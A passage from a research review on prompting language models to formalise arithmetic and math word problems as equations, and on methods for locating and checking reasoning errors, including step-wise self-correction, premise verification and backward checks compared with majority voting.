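4. An algebra program solves the system. If it can't, the model finishes from its own working.

Nitarach and colleagues compared F-1 with a simplified version of Formulate-and-Solve, which leaves out the worked examples and the algebra program and only asks the model to write a system of equations and solve it. On FinanceMath, the two prompts tied at 64.0% with GPT-5, and F-1 led by 56.0% to 51.5% with the smaller Qwen3. On 674 OlympiadBench mathematics problems, they tied at 78.6% with Qwen3, and the simplified Formulate-and-Solve led by 87.1% to 86.4% with GPT-5. GPT-5 scored 87.2% on the same problems with no instructions about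 method.

The scores were close, but on 7.6% to 15.7% of the problems, one prompt succeeded and the other failed. Nitarach and colleagues take this as evidence that the methods differ in kind. It could equally be ordinary variation between runs, since they didn't measure how often repeating the same prompt would change the result. The close scores are not evidence about the original Formulate-and-Solve, which used an algebra program to prevent the errors a model makes after writing a correct equation.

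### Where the failures began

Those errors turned out to be the most common kind. Nitarach and colleagues took 88 problems that GPT-5 or Gemini had failed with F-1, and had three other models judge where each solution went wrong. The judges were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. All three gave a usable verdict on 86 cases, and the majority verdicts were:

| Verdict | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
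| Right equation, later error | 63 | 73.3% |
| Wrong equation, which led to a wrong answer | 22 | 25.6% |
| Wrong equation, from which the model recovered | 1 | 1.2% |

Misunderstanding was the main cause of failure in the counts for LaMDA and GPT-3 on GSM8K, whereas formalisation errors account for only about a quarter of the failures here. This is encouraging for formalised prompts, because a reader or a program can look for errors in later lines without reinterpreting the problem. However, nobody tested whether these later errors were easy to find, and not all of them were necessarily arithmetic errors. A third of the sample came from proofs, where a later error could be a gap in the argument. There is also no matching count for chain of thought, so the equations may not have changed the mix of errors.

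The judges often disagreed on individual cases. They were unanimous on 52 of the 86, and Fleiss' kappa, a measure of their overall agreement, was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each judge put between 65% and 73% of the failures in the "right equation" group, so the rough proportions are more trustworthy than any single verdict. However, the judges could all make the same mistakes, and the comparison included no human labels.

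Nitarach and colleagues take the 1.2% as a sign that models rarely correct a wrong equation, but their sample can't show this because it contains only failures. A model that notices and fixes a wrong equation will usually reach the right answer, which keeps its solution out of the sample. Suppose a model starts with a wrong equation on 100 problems, corrects it and reaches the right answer on 60, and gets the other 40 wrong. It has corrected most of its wrong equations, but a researcher who reads only the 40 failures will find no successful corrections. Measuring the correction rate would require checking the equations in the correct solutions too.

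### Asking GPT-5 to check its equations

In a separate experiment that looked at correction more directly, Nitarach and colleagues added an instruction between writing the equations and solving them. The model had to reread the problem and check whether the equations represented every given, the target and any constraints. If it found a wrong sign, a missing variable or the wrong equation, it had to revise the equations before solving them. Otherwise it had to write "Equations verified." and proceed.

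They tried this with GPT-5 on the 200 FinanceMath problems, and accuracy rose from 64.0% to 64.5%. With the check, GPT-5 solved nine problems it had missed without it and missed eight it had solved, a difference that two runs of the same prompt might also produce. The responses used 28.8% more tokens, the word fragments that models process. GPT-5 marked the equations correct in all 200 responses and never revised one at the checking step.

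With the check, 71 of the 200 answers were still wrong. If about a quarter of these began with a wrong equation, as in the sample of failures, GPT-5 would have approved about 18 wrong equations and flagged none. As a detector, the step would then have perfect specificity but zero recall. This agrees with other evidence that models often miss their own errors, and putting the equations on separate lines didn't help here, even with an instruction that referred directly to them.

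The result is narrower than it looks because the experiment could only count revisions in the visible response, and GPT-5 does hidden reasoning before it writes that response. It may have tried several equations, rejected the bad ones and finished the problem before writing the equation that it then "verified". The instruction also supplied a ready-made sentence for declaring success. A prompt that required a separate comparison for each fact given in the problem might have worked better.

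The test was also too small to rule out a modest benefit. Only 17 problems were solved under one prompt but not the other. For a significant gain, writing the equations would have had to win at least 13 of those and lose no more than 4, an improvement of 4.5 points. Nitarach and colleagues acknowledge that another wording, another benchmark or a smaller model could give a different result. They think a separate model call before solving begins is more promising, but they didn't test one.

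### When there is no equation to write

To see what the prompt does on a task it wasn't designed for, Nitarach and colleagues had three models put 250 lists of words in alphabetical order.

| Model | Chain of thought | F-1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0 | 46.8 | −49.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.4 | 56.0 | −42.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 93.2 | 88.4 | −4.8 |

GPT-5 followed the instruction literally. It treated sorting as an algebra problem, gave the words index numbers and wrote a formula for rearranging them. Nitarach and colleagues report "consistent answer-format errors and occasional sorting mistakes", so GPT-5 may often have sorted the words correctly but given the answer in a format that the scoring program rejected. They think Qwen3 did better because it partly overrode the instruction while reasoning.

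The result shows that a capable model may follow a layout that makes no sense for the task. Sorting words doesn't require equations, so the result doesn't mean that F-1 would halve a model's score in arithmetic. But some questions in an arithmetic set may call for counting, comparing or reading a table, and a prompt that always requires an equation could cause problems on those.

### Do prescribed formats harm reasoning?

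A layout could also do harm on problems that suit it if following it interferes with solving them. Most research on this concerns machine-readable formats such as JSON, which puts information into labelled fields with strict punctuation.

Fan's experiment is the closest to a formalised prompt. The JSON fields asked for the known values, the approach, the steps with a check of each, and the answer. Another prompt asked for the same things in ordinary prose, which separates the effect of the requested content from that of the punctuation. On 100 GSM8K problems, JSON changed the scores of four models by no more than four points. On 100 difficult competition problems, the results depended strongly on the model:

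| Model | Chain of thought | Same requests in prose | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

The longer list of requests lowered Haiku's and GPT-4o-mini's scores by eight or nine points even in prose, and JSON lowered them by another 28 and 19 points, respectively. Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of room in 49% of its JSON responses, and when Fan quadrupled the length limit, its score recovered to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never ran out of room and hardly improved with the higher limit. Sonnet's stability is also less certain than it appears in the table, because two later reruns with the same JSON prompt scored only 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the lower scores to a change in how the provider ran the model.

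The format also introduced errors of kinds that a formalised layout should expose. Fan examined 81 problems that Haiku, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini solved with a chain of thought but not with JSON. Thirty of the failures came from omitted reasoning and 22 from arithmetic. Haiku mostly left out reasoning, while GPT-4o more often kept the right approach and miscalculated.

Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas. Just asking for one of these formats lowered the average accuracy of each of the six open-weight models (models that anyone can download) by 0.9 to 6.6 points on mathematics, science and logic problems. Three of the four commercial models improved by 1.2 to 2.5 points. This fits QuaSAR's results, where the layout helped large models and hurt small ones.

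Developers can also enforce a format by blocking any token that would break it. Lee and colleagues found that this did less damage than the request itself. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) supports this finding with tests of eleven open models. When the prompt and format stayed the same, enforcement did no harm and often helped, mainly by preventing unusable answers. By contrast, in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), requesting JSON changed the accuracy of three models by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for one model and 25.3 for another. The harm from enforcement evidently varies a lot between models, but a formalised prompt avoids it because it only requests a layout.

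Letting the model reason before it fills in the format removes most of the loss. When Lee and colleagues had the open models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call, accuracy rose significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and fell in two. Fan's two weaker models recovered 80% and 87% of their losses when they reasoned before writing the JSON. The reasoning and the formatted answer can also share a single response. *Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a format for logic problems in which each part begins with a field for free reasoning. The format's accuracy was within 0.1 points of a chain of thought on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others.

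A formalised prompt could use the same order, with free working first and then the variables, equations and substitutions. That would probably keep the score from dropping, but the model may fit its equations to an answer it has already reached, and a wrong step in the free working might not appear in the lines that a reader checks.

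## Do separated steps help a model find where it went wrong?

GPT-5 approved its own equations 200 times out of 200 when it had to judge them all at once. Formalised prompts might help by replacing one broad question with many narrower ones. To check the line 408 − 35 = 373 in the baker solution, a checker needs only the product from the previous line and the number of rolls kept. The rest of the solution can distract it.

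Narrow questions depend on having separate steps and knowing which quantities each step uses, neither of which requires algebra. Several research groups have tested separate steps and stated inputs in ordinary language, so their results show what this part of the layout can do without symbols.

### Going back to the first wrong step

Tyen and colleagues had found that models can correct a mistake when somebody tells them where it is. Researchers at Meta and Columbia University wanted to know whether a model could find the place itself. Their method is Thought-ICS, short for Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts, and *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, which they revised in December 2026, describes it in full:

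1. The model writes one step per paragraph, and each step has to make a single observation, calculation or deduction. A program stops the model at every paragraph break and then asks for the next step.
2. The researchers compare the final answer with the answer key, which serves as an oracle. If the answer is right, the process ends.
3. If it is wrong, the model sees its steps with numbers attached. It has to name the first one that it can't justify from the problem and the earlier steps, without solving the problem again.
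4. The program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from the text that remains.

The cycle can repeat up to ten times. In one example, Qwen2.5-32B had to find the distance between two parallel lines in space. In step 3 it selected a method that doesn't give that distance, and in step 4 it applied the method. Given only the information that the answer was wrong, the model identified step 4 as the error. Step 3 stayed in place, so the next attempt used the same approach and failed too. The model then identified step 3 as the error, switched to a standard formula and got the right answer, 7.

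The researchers tested eight models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS families, with 3 to 120 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model attempted 540 problems from six benchmarks: three of competition mathematics and one each of arithmetic word problems (MathQA), commonsense questions and graduate-level science.

For comparison, they joined the same steps into continuous text. The model then had to quote the exact words where the error began, and a program searched for the quotation and cut the text there. Both versions used the same wrong solutions, so neither contained easier errors.

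Separate steps raised the models' accuracy by 15 to 31 percentage points and led to 34% more corrections than continuous text. Depending on the model, the retained text was error-free in 36–90% of cases with separate steps and in 17–67% without them. With separate steps, restarting from error-free text succeeded 2.7 times as often as restarting from text that still contained the mistake.

The last figure may overstate how much finding the right place helps, because a problem on which a model can spot its first error is probably also easier to solve. "Clean" is also a generous standard, since a model that always blamed step 1 would score 100% even though it would just be starting over each time. The larger models, however, usually chose a step at or near the first error.

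### Pointing at an error or recognising it

Much of the advantage came from having fewer unusable attempts to locate the error, rather than from better judgement. In the continuous version, 26.9% of attempts were unusable, typically because the program couldn't find the quoted words in the solution. With numbered steps, only 0.8% were unusable. Among the usable attempts, the share that left clean text was almost the same, at about 65% for continuous text and 66% for numbered steps.

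The corrections follow the same pattern:

| Model | Unusable quotations | Problems corrected with quotations | Problems corrected with step numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 46% | 92 | 157 |
| Llama 8B | 19% | 130 | 165 |
| Llama 70B | 5% | 73 | 81 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 58% | 35 | 90 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 18% | 88 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 11% | 74 | 79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 31% | 89 | 116 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21% | 82 | 100 |

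Step numbers helped most for the models whose quotations failed most often, adding 65 corrections for Llama 3B and 55 for Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 70B and Qwen2.5 32B quoted more reliably and gained only 8 and 5. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving the model an easy way to refer to a step.

Separate steps may help larger models judge where the first error is. On solutions where both versions gave a usable location, models with at least 14 billion parameters chose a step after the first error 25% of the time with separate steps and 30% without. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The three smaller models showed no clear improvement.

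On MathQA, the benchmark closest to this report's subject, step numbers made little difference to the five larger models. Their final accuracy ranged from one point lower than with quotations to three points higher. The oracle also makes all these results better than an ordinary user could expect. MathQA and two of the other benchmarks are multiple-choice, so a model that gets up to ten more attempts and stops as soon as it is right will sometimes succeed by luck.

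In a follow-up on training, *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), the Meta and Columbia group compared restarting from the step the model had identified as wrong with restarting from a random step. Their program returned to an earlier point in a failed solution, had the model write several new endings, and trained it on which ones succeeded. Restarting from the step the model had identified worked consistently better. So a model's choice of step is informative, even though it is often wrong.

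### How firm is the "first error"?

The clean-text figures depend on knowing where each solution first went wrong. Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku each chose a step, with no human labelling, and the researchers used the one that at least two models chose, or the median if all three differed. All three chose the same step in 68% of solutions, and their choices were within one step of each other in 79%. They are all Anthropic models and could make the same mistakes, so the figures are better for comparing the two versions than as absolute rates.

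Human experts also often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists and a pair of AI models separately mark the first false step in numbered solutions to very hard physics questions. When the physicists and the models both marked a step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs of annotators agreed on the exact step 43% of the time.

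The same experiment shows that numbering the steps isn't enough to make errors easy to locate. Eight checkers, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, identified the exact faulty step in an average of 26% of the flawed solutions without the reference answer and 38% with it. The physics problems were far harder than school arithmetic, and some of the failures must reflect disagreement about which step to label as the error.

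### Without an answer key

When the models had to judge their own answers, Thought-ICS corrected 10.8% of the responses that were wrong at first and spoiled 3.9% of those that were right. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If a is that share, the expected gain in percentage points is

10.8 × (1 − a) − 3.9 × a

which is positive only when a is below about 73%. At the 94% that DeepSeek-Chat reached on harder GSM8K problems, the same rates would lower the score by about three points. A model that accurate would probably spoil fewer right answers, but the calculation shows why a method that helps on olympiad problems may do harm on easy arithmetic.

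Across all checks, the models had 75.7% recall and 74.9% specificity. Recall rose over successive rounds, while specificity fell sharply. Part of that fall is a selection effect, because correct answers that a model accepts leave the cycle early and those it rejects stay in.

A model can also report a mistake that isn't there if it is misled into treating a correct solution as wrong. Yeadon and colleagues gave seven checkers correct solutions together with a wrong reference answer that the prompt described as correct. The share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and in 83% of the newly flagged cases the checker located the error in a step in the middle of the reasoning. A checker can therefore name a specific step even when that step contains no error.

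To improve the self-check, the Meta and Columbia group had the model write up to five questions about the facts and calculations in its solution, answer each one without seeing the solution, and compare the results. The model then passes its criticism on to the later stages. Across all six benchmarks, this raised the scores of the two GPT-OSS models by 16 and 22 points and changed the others by between −0.4 and +3.9 points. But Self-Refine, an older method in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole answer, helped GPT-OSS almost as much, so separate steps can't explain most of that gain. On MathQA, the eight models together had 565 of 800 answers right before correction and 563 after.

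### Checking a step against its premises

When the model looks for its error, Thought-ICS shows it the whole solution. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) tested whether a checker does better with less to read. They define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, with none that could be left out.

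The solver can write its solution in any layout. Once the solution is finished, a model lists the premises of each step, then checks the step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against those premises alone. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and premises and marks every sound step that depends on a faulty one as an "accumulation error". If the baker solution had 17·24 = 398, then 398 − 35 = 363 would be an accumulation error, because the subtraction is correct but starts from a wrong number.

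The test set had 607 solutions to problems from GSM8K and three other collections. About a third were correct solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, and about a third were incorrect solutions by the same model. The rest were originally correct solutions to which GPT-4o had added an error, changing the later steps to match. OpenAI's o1-preview labelled every step, and the researchers disagreed with its error labels in 5 of the 71 samples they inspected.

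In the baseline, the checker read the problem and all earlier steps, then classified the current step directly. The table shows how often two checkers classified steps correctly in the GSM8K solutions with naturally occurring errors.

| Checker | What it read | Correct steps | Steps with a new error | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | All earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
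| Llama-3.1-70B | Premises | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | Premises | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

The largest gains were for accumulation errors, but these don't matter for finding the first mistake, and a program assigned that label once the links were in place. The gains for new errors were 14 points and 7 points. Some of that improvement may not come from shorter inputs, because the premise method runs two separate checks on each step and flags the step if either fails. That should flag more steps whatever input the checker gets.

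It does produce more false alarms with some checkers. On fully correct GSM8K solutions, the share of steps that Llama-3.1-70B accepted as correct fell from 98.6% to 94.7%. If the checker's mistakes were independent, a correct seven-step solution would pass without a false alarm 91% of the time at the higher rate and 68% at the lower. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell further, from 91.9% to 65.4% of steps, while GPT-4o improved slightly.

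Strong models could work out most premises themselves: on GSM8K, GPT-4o found 94% and Llama-3.1-70B found 98%. Both checked steps about as well with their own lists of premises as with the reference lists, so a solution that states its inputs may save such a checker some work without making it more accurate. Planted errors were much easier to identify than natural ones. With premises, GPT-4o classified 87% of steps correctly in solutions with planted errors and 65% in naturally wrong ones. An experiment that plants errors in two layouts could still compare the layouts fairly, but its detection rates would probably be higher than those for natural errors.

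### Asking about one claim at a time

Node-wise Consistency Verification (*NCV*; Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each step into individual claims, or nodes. The checker reads the problem and the claims it has already accepted, then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the next one. It votes three times on each claim, and the process stops at the first rejection.

They used ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which human experts had marked the first wrong step. A checker has to name that step or recognise that there is none. Its score, called F1, combines the share of correct solutions it accepts (c) with the share of wrong solutions in which it names the right step (e):

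F1 = 2ce / (c + e)

A checker can't do well on this measure by accepting everything or rejecting everything. For Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over four levels of difficulty, the results were:

| Method | F1 | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole solution, with reasoning | 45.2 | 177 |
| Majority of eight such readings | 49.3 | 1,619 |
| One yes-or-no verdict per claim | 54.9 | not reported |
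| Three yes-or-no verdicts per claim | 61.4 | 28 |
| Three verdicts per claim, with reasoning | 69.0 | not reported |

Splitting the solution raised the score by almost ten points, even without voting or written reasoning from the checker. This is the clearest evidence that asking a narrower question can help, but the paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its main comparison lists 69.0 as the score for the short yes-or-no version, while its later breakdown lists 69.0 as the score for the version with reasoning. The main figures for other models may have the same problem.

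Checking solutions claim by claim also produced more false alarms. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5-32B accepted 87.6% of correct solutions when it read them whole and 67.6% when it checked them claim by claim. The share of wrong solutions in which it correctly identified the faulty step rose from 22.4% to 55.9%.

### The gain on arithmetic word problems

Two groups have tested these methods on the 400 GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench. Zhang and colleagues tested their own method. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, reran the premise method as a baseline for their new method. The table compares F1 scores for reading the whole solution with scores for checking it in parts. The premise method's F1 scores are calculated from the two accuracies that Wang, Yang and colleagues report.

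| Checker | Whole solution → premises | Whole solution → single claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.6 → 68.6 | 59.8 → 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.1 → 71.7 | 75.6 → 75.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79.4 → 74.3 | 78.6 → 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.0 → 80.3 | not tested |

Only Qwen2.5-32B clearly benefited, and it was the weakest of the four at checking whole solutions. For the stronger checkers, splitting up a short arithmetic solution made no difference or lowered their scores. The whole-solution scores in the rerun come from the official ProcessBench leaderboard, so differences in prompts may account for part of the change.

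Wang, Yang and colleagues suggest that local checks can fail because a step may look fine given everything before it and cause trouble only when a later step uses it. In the parallel-lines example, the model first placed the mistake in step 4 when it was in step 3. Their method therefore also checks whether each step gives the next one a valid basis, then tries repairing the suspected steps to see which repair removes the conflict. It identified the faulty step in 68–81% of the wrong GSM8K solutions, depending on the checker, compared with 46–81% for reading each solution as a whole.

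Longer chains make the problem worse. On an artificial addition task in which every dependency is explicit, a method that checks only forwards scored 99.4% on the smallest problems and 46.6% on the largest. Looking at the next step as well raised the score on the largest problems to 56.5%. Showing exactly which numbers each line uses evidently isn't enough to make checking reliable when a solution is long.

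### Steps in words and steps in symbols

None of these methods requires variables or equations. The Thought-ICS prompt specifies steps of one or two sentences, and the other two methods split up whatever the solver wrote. The experiments support the idea that splitting a solution into small judgements can help a checker, at least when the checker is weaker or the problems are harder, but they don't test whether adding symbols helps.

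A proper test would keep the steps the same size and change only the notation. In the baker solution, one version would have "revenue = (t·r − k)·p" and the other "multiply the number of trays by the rolls per tray, subtract the rolls kept, and multiply the result by the price of a roll". Both lines use the same four inputs and can contain the same error. No published study appears to have asked models to check pairs like these.

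Symbols could make errors easier or harder for a checker to find. A variable identifies what it refers to more exactly than a phrase does, which could help a checker that is poor at working out which premises a step relies on. But the checker also has to keep track of what each letter means, and bare letters made a small Llama model worse at solving problems in Chung and Toshniwal's experiment. The case for symbols is stronger when the checker is an algebra program, because it can't use the verbal version.

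The closest studies each lack part of the comparison between symbolic steps and steps in words. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) tests step-by-step checking on linear equations with one unknown, where the first wrong line is unambiguous, but it has no matching solutions in words. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) asks models to explain the steps of proofs. GPT-4o gave answers for only 200 of 3,904 steps, so more formal text doesn't ensure that a model can explain every line. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) comes closest. It presents the same arithmetic problems in six layouts, with a planted error in each, but the layouts differ in more than notation, and people rather than models check the solutions.

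## Can a second calculation from the same variables reveal an error?

A checker that reads a solution, in words or in symbols, sees the lines that contain the error. Once a model has named the quantities in a problem, it can also recalculate a result another way, without using those lines, and check whether the two results agree.

Researchers have tried two kinds of check. In a backward check, a program hides one number from the problem and the model calculates that number from the proposed answer. If the result differs from the hidden number, the proposed answer is probably wrong. In the other check, the model solves the problem once with numbers and once with letters, or in two notations, and a program compares the results.

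### Working backwards from the baker's revenue

The correct answer to the baker problem is 1,119 dollars. We can check it by treating the number of trays, t, as unknown and solving (24t − 35)·3 = 1119. This gives 24t = 408 and t = 17, which matches the number of trays in the problem.

Now suppose the model calculated 17·24 as 398 and answered 1089. Solving (24t − 35)·3 = 1089 gives t ≈ 16.6 instead of 17, which reveals the error. Repeating the mistake would hide it, but that is unlikely because solving for t involves dividing 398 by 24, not multiplying 17 by 24.

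A second calculation can miss the formalisation error t·r·p − k, which led to 1189. If the model reuses the same equation, it solves 72t − 35 = 1189 and gets exactly 17, so the wrong answer passes. The error is exposed only if the model writes a new, correct equation, which gives t ≈ 17.97. A substitution error also passes if the model puts 53 in for k again.

| Error | Answer | Trays, reusing the written working | Trays, with a correct new equation |
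|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation (17·24 = 398) | 1089 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| Substitution (53 for k) | 1065 | 17 | 16.25 |
| Formalisation (t·r·p − k) | 1189 | 17 | 17.97 |
| Missing step (t·r·p) | 1224 | 17 | 18.46 |

Which number is hidden also matters. Hiding k instead of t exposes the substitution error even with the old equation, because (408 − k)·3 = 1065 gives k = 53, but the problem has 35. It also exposes the missing step, because t·r·p contains no k to solve for. The formalisation error still passes, because 1224 − k = 1189 gives k = 35, which matches the problem.

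A failed check shows that there is an error but not where it is. For example, a result of 16.6 trays shows that something is wrong with 1089, but doesn't identify which line to fix.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between two calculations is good evidence that an answer is right only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are right, and a second calculation agrees with 90% of those. If it agrees with only 10% of the wrong answers, agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 97%. If it usually repeats the first calculation's mistake, and so agrees with 80% of the wrong answers, agreement raises the chance only to 82%.

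Real checks seem to fall in between. *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2023) found that models recovered a hidden number about twice as often when given a right answer as when given a wrong one. At that ratio, one successful recovery would raise the chance that an answer is right from 80% to 89%.

A model that starts again from the problem text may still write the same faulty equation. *Get an A in Math* (Wu, Jiang and Shen, 2023) gives an example in which Haley has 27 music files and 42 video files and deletes 11 files. GPT-3 subtracted 11 from both kinds and answered 47 instead of 58. For the backward check, it was given the answer 47 and the problem with the 27 hidden, without its earlier working. It repeated the mistake by writing 47 = (X − 11) + (42 − 11). Solving this correctly gives X = 27, which matches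 the hidden number, so the wrong answer would have passed. The check caught the error only because GPT-3 also made an algebra mistake and got X = 58.

Sometimes, though, working backwards makes the right equation easier to find. *Large Language Models Can Self-Correct with Key Condition Verification* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem about a man who spends 3,500 rupees a month and saves 12.5% of his income. The model calculated his income by adding 12.5% of his spending to the 3,500, which gave 3,937.50. The backward problem gave this income and hid the spending, so the natural step was to take 12.5% of the income. The resulting spending was about 3,445 rather than 3,500, which exposed the formalisation error, and the model got the right answer, 4,000, on its next attempt.

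### How the backward checks worked

*Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) used backward checks to choose between answers. The model solved each problem five times. For each different answer, a program hid the numbers in the problem one at a time, and the model tried ten times to recover each. The method selected the answer with the most successful recoveries. For the baker problem, which has four numbers, this could require 200 backward solutions in addition to the five forward ones.

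The check helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. On 601 GSM8K problems where the five attempts included both, using the check to choose an answer gave a right one 58.9% of the time, compared with 35.7% for a random choice.

Jiang and colleagues simplified the backward question and combined the result with an ordinary vote. In their example, three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69, and the task is to find the smallest. Of 40 solutions, 24 gave 23 and only 16 gave the right answer, 21. With the 69 hidden, all ten backward solutions from 21 recovered it, while all ten from 23 gave 75. Their method, FOBAR, scores each answer by

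√(share of the votes × share of the successful recoveries)

which is √(0.4 × 1) ≈ 0.63 for 21 and practically zero for 23.

A method that chooses between answers can't help if none of them is right. Jiang and colleagues looked at 505 problems that GPT-3.5-Turbo got wrong by majority vote, and in 211 of them none of the solutions reached the right answer.

Progressive Rectification Prompting, the method in *Get an A in Math*, checks one answer at a time. A program hides a random number in the problem, and the model tries to recover it. If the model fails, the next prompt repeats the problem and adds that the answer is "likely not" the rejected one. This can go on for up to five rounds. Key condition verification, which Wu, Zeng and colleagues developed from this method, works in much the same way, but it runs for up to three rounds and hides a number from the sentence most closely related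 to the question.

Such checks also reject some correct answers. Wu, Jiang and Shen gave GPT-3 answers known to be correct and had it recover a randomly hidden number from each problem. It succeeded 88.2% of the time on one set of problems and 89.5% on another, which is the check's specificity, or the share of correct answers it accepts. When the model had to recover every number in the problem, specificity fell to 74.5% and 78.8%. A false alarm does more harm here than in most checks because the next prompt then steers the model away from the correct answer.

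Some false alarms are unavoidable because the hidden number can't always be recovered. If the number is irrelevant to the answer, the model should reply "Unknown", as the prompt allows, but the program counts that as a failure. Rounding causes a similar problem. Suppose Jerry must collect 9 trays from one table and 7 from another, carrying 8 at a time. He needs two trips, but he would also need two for any number of trays from 2 to 9 on the first table. *ReverseMath* (2026), which turns solved problems into new ones by hiding a number, filters out problems that have no unique answer or that reveal the hidden number elsewhere in the text. A backward check needs a similar filter.

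### Do backward checks beat a majority vote?

The extra calls could instead be used to generate more solutions and take a majority vote. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems answered correctly with one solution, with a vote and with a backward check.

| Method | Model | One solution | Vote | Backward check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.8 | 78.0 | 65.1 |
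| The same method, rerun by Jiang and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.2 | 81.9 | 74.9 |
| FOBAR | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 77.2 | 81.9 | 85.1 |
| FOBAR | GPT-4 | 93.4 | 94.8 | 95.4 |
| Progressive Rectification Prompting | GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) | 60.8 | 70.7 | 73.6 |
| Key condition verification | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 78.6 | lower than with the check | 87.1 |

Weng and colleagues emphasise the gain from 60.8% to 65.1%, but voting alone produced a gain four times as large. Adding their check to the vote raised the score from 78.00% to 78.32%, or about four problems in 1,319. In the rerun, using the check to choose between the two most popular answers scored lower than both the vote and a single solution. Jiang and colleagues attribute part of this to a step in which the model rewrites each question and answer as a statement, sometimes wrongly.

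FOBAR beat the vote, but it used more model calls. Both methods started from the same ten solutions, and FOBAR then added eight backward solutions for each pairing of a number in the problem with a candidate answer. With two candidate answers, the baker problem would need 64 more solutions. Jiang and colleagues reply that voting had levelled off by then, so using the extra calls for more votes would have helped little.

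The comparison for Progressive Rectification Prompting is closer to fair. The method writes at most 11 solutions: the original, five checks and five new attempts. The vote it was compared with used ten. The method scored 12.8 points higher than a single solution, and voting alone scored 9.9 points higher. The remaining 2.9 points may well be a real benefit of checking, although Wu, Jiang and Shen matched the number of solutions only roughly and didn't count tokens.

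Wu, Zeng and colleagues report that key condition verification was more accurate than voting and used fewer tokens. But their vote used only three solutions, the fewest that allow a majority when one differs. They also report that the method changed 8.2% of answers on GSM8K from wrong to right and 2.5% from right to wrong, compared with 7.6% and 9.1% for an older method that tells the model to find its own mistakes. If these are shares of all problems, the net gain from key condition verification is 5.7 points, which doesn't match the 8.5 in their main results. GPT-4 also improved with the check, from 95.5% to 97.6%, but they report no voting result for comparison.

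Later studies suggest that majority voting is hard to beat when other methods get the same computing budget. *Reasoning in Token Economies (2024)* gave several elaborate methods and majority voting up to 20 calls or 10,000 tokens per question, and voting usually matched or beat them. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, compared seven methods with voting that used the same number of tokens, testing small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K and a harder set. None was reliably better than voting, and voting did better in all 18 comparisons in which the model inspected its own output. Neither study tested backward checks, which could do better because the model solves a new problem instead of judging its old solution.

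The newest version, *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), adds mathematical tools for exact calculations. It combines a backward check of the answer with a forward check of the reasoning. Zou and colleagues added the forward check because an answer can satisfy every condition in the problem and still be incomplete. For example, x = 3 passes a backward check for x² = 9, but a question asking for all solutions also needs −3. Both checks must pass on the same solution, so any revision cancels earlier passes. Across seven settings of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models, BiVerify beat the best rival by 13.5 points on 170 competition problems. The voting baseline again used only three solutions.

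### Comparing letters with numbers

In *MathPrompter*, Imani, Du and Shrivastava (2023) made a different kind of comparison by replacing the numbers in each problem with letters. They had GPT-3 write both an algebraic expression and a Python function for the answer. A program then evaluated both with several sets of random values and, if the results agreed, put the original numbers back in.

Testing both calculations on random values is stricter than comparing their final answers. For the problem about Jerry's trays, GPT-3 wrote the algebraic expression (B + C)/A and a Python function that rounds up to whole trips. Both give 2 for his 16 trays, but with 17 trays they would give 2.125 and 3, which shows that the algebraic expression is wrong in general.

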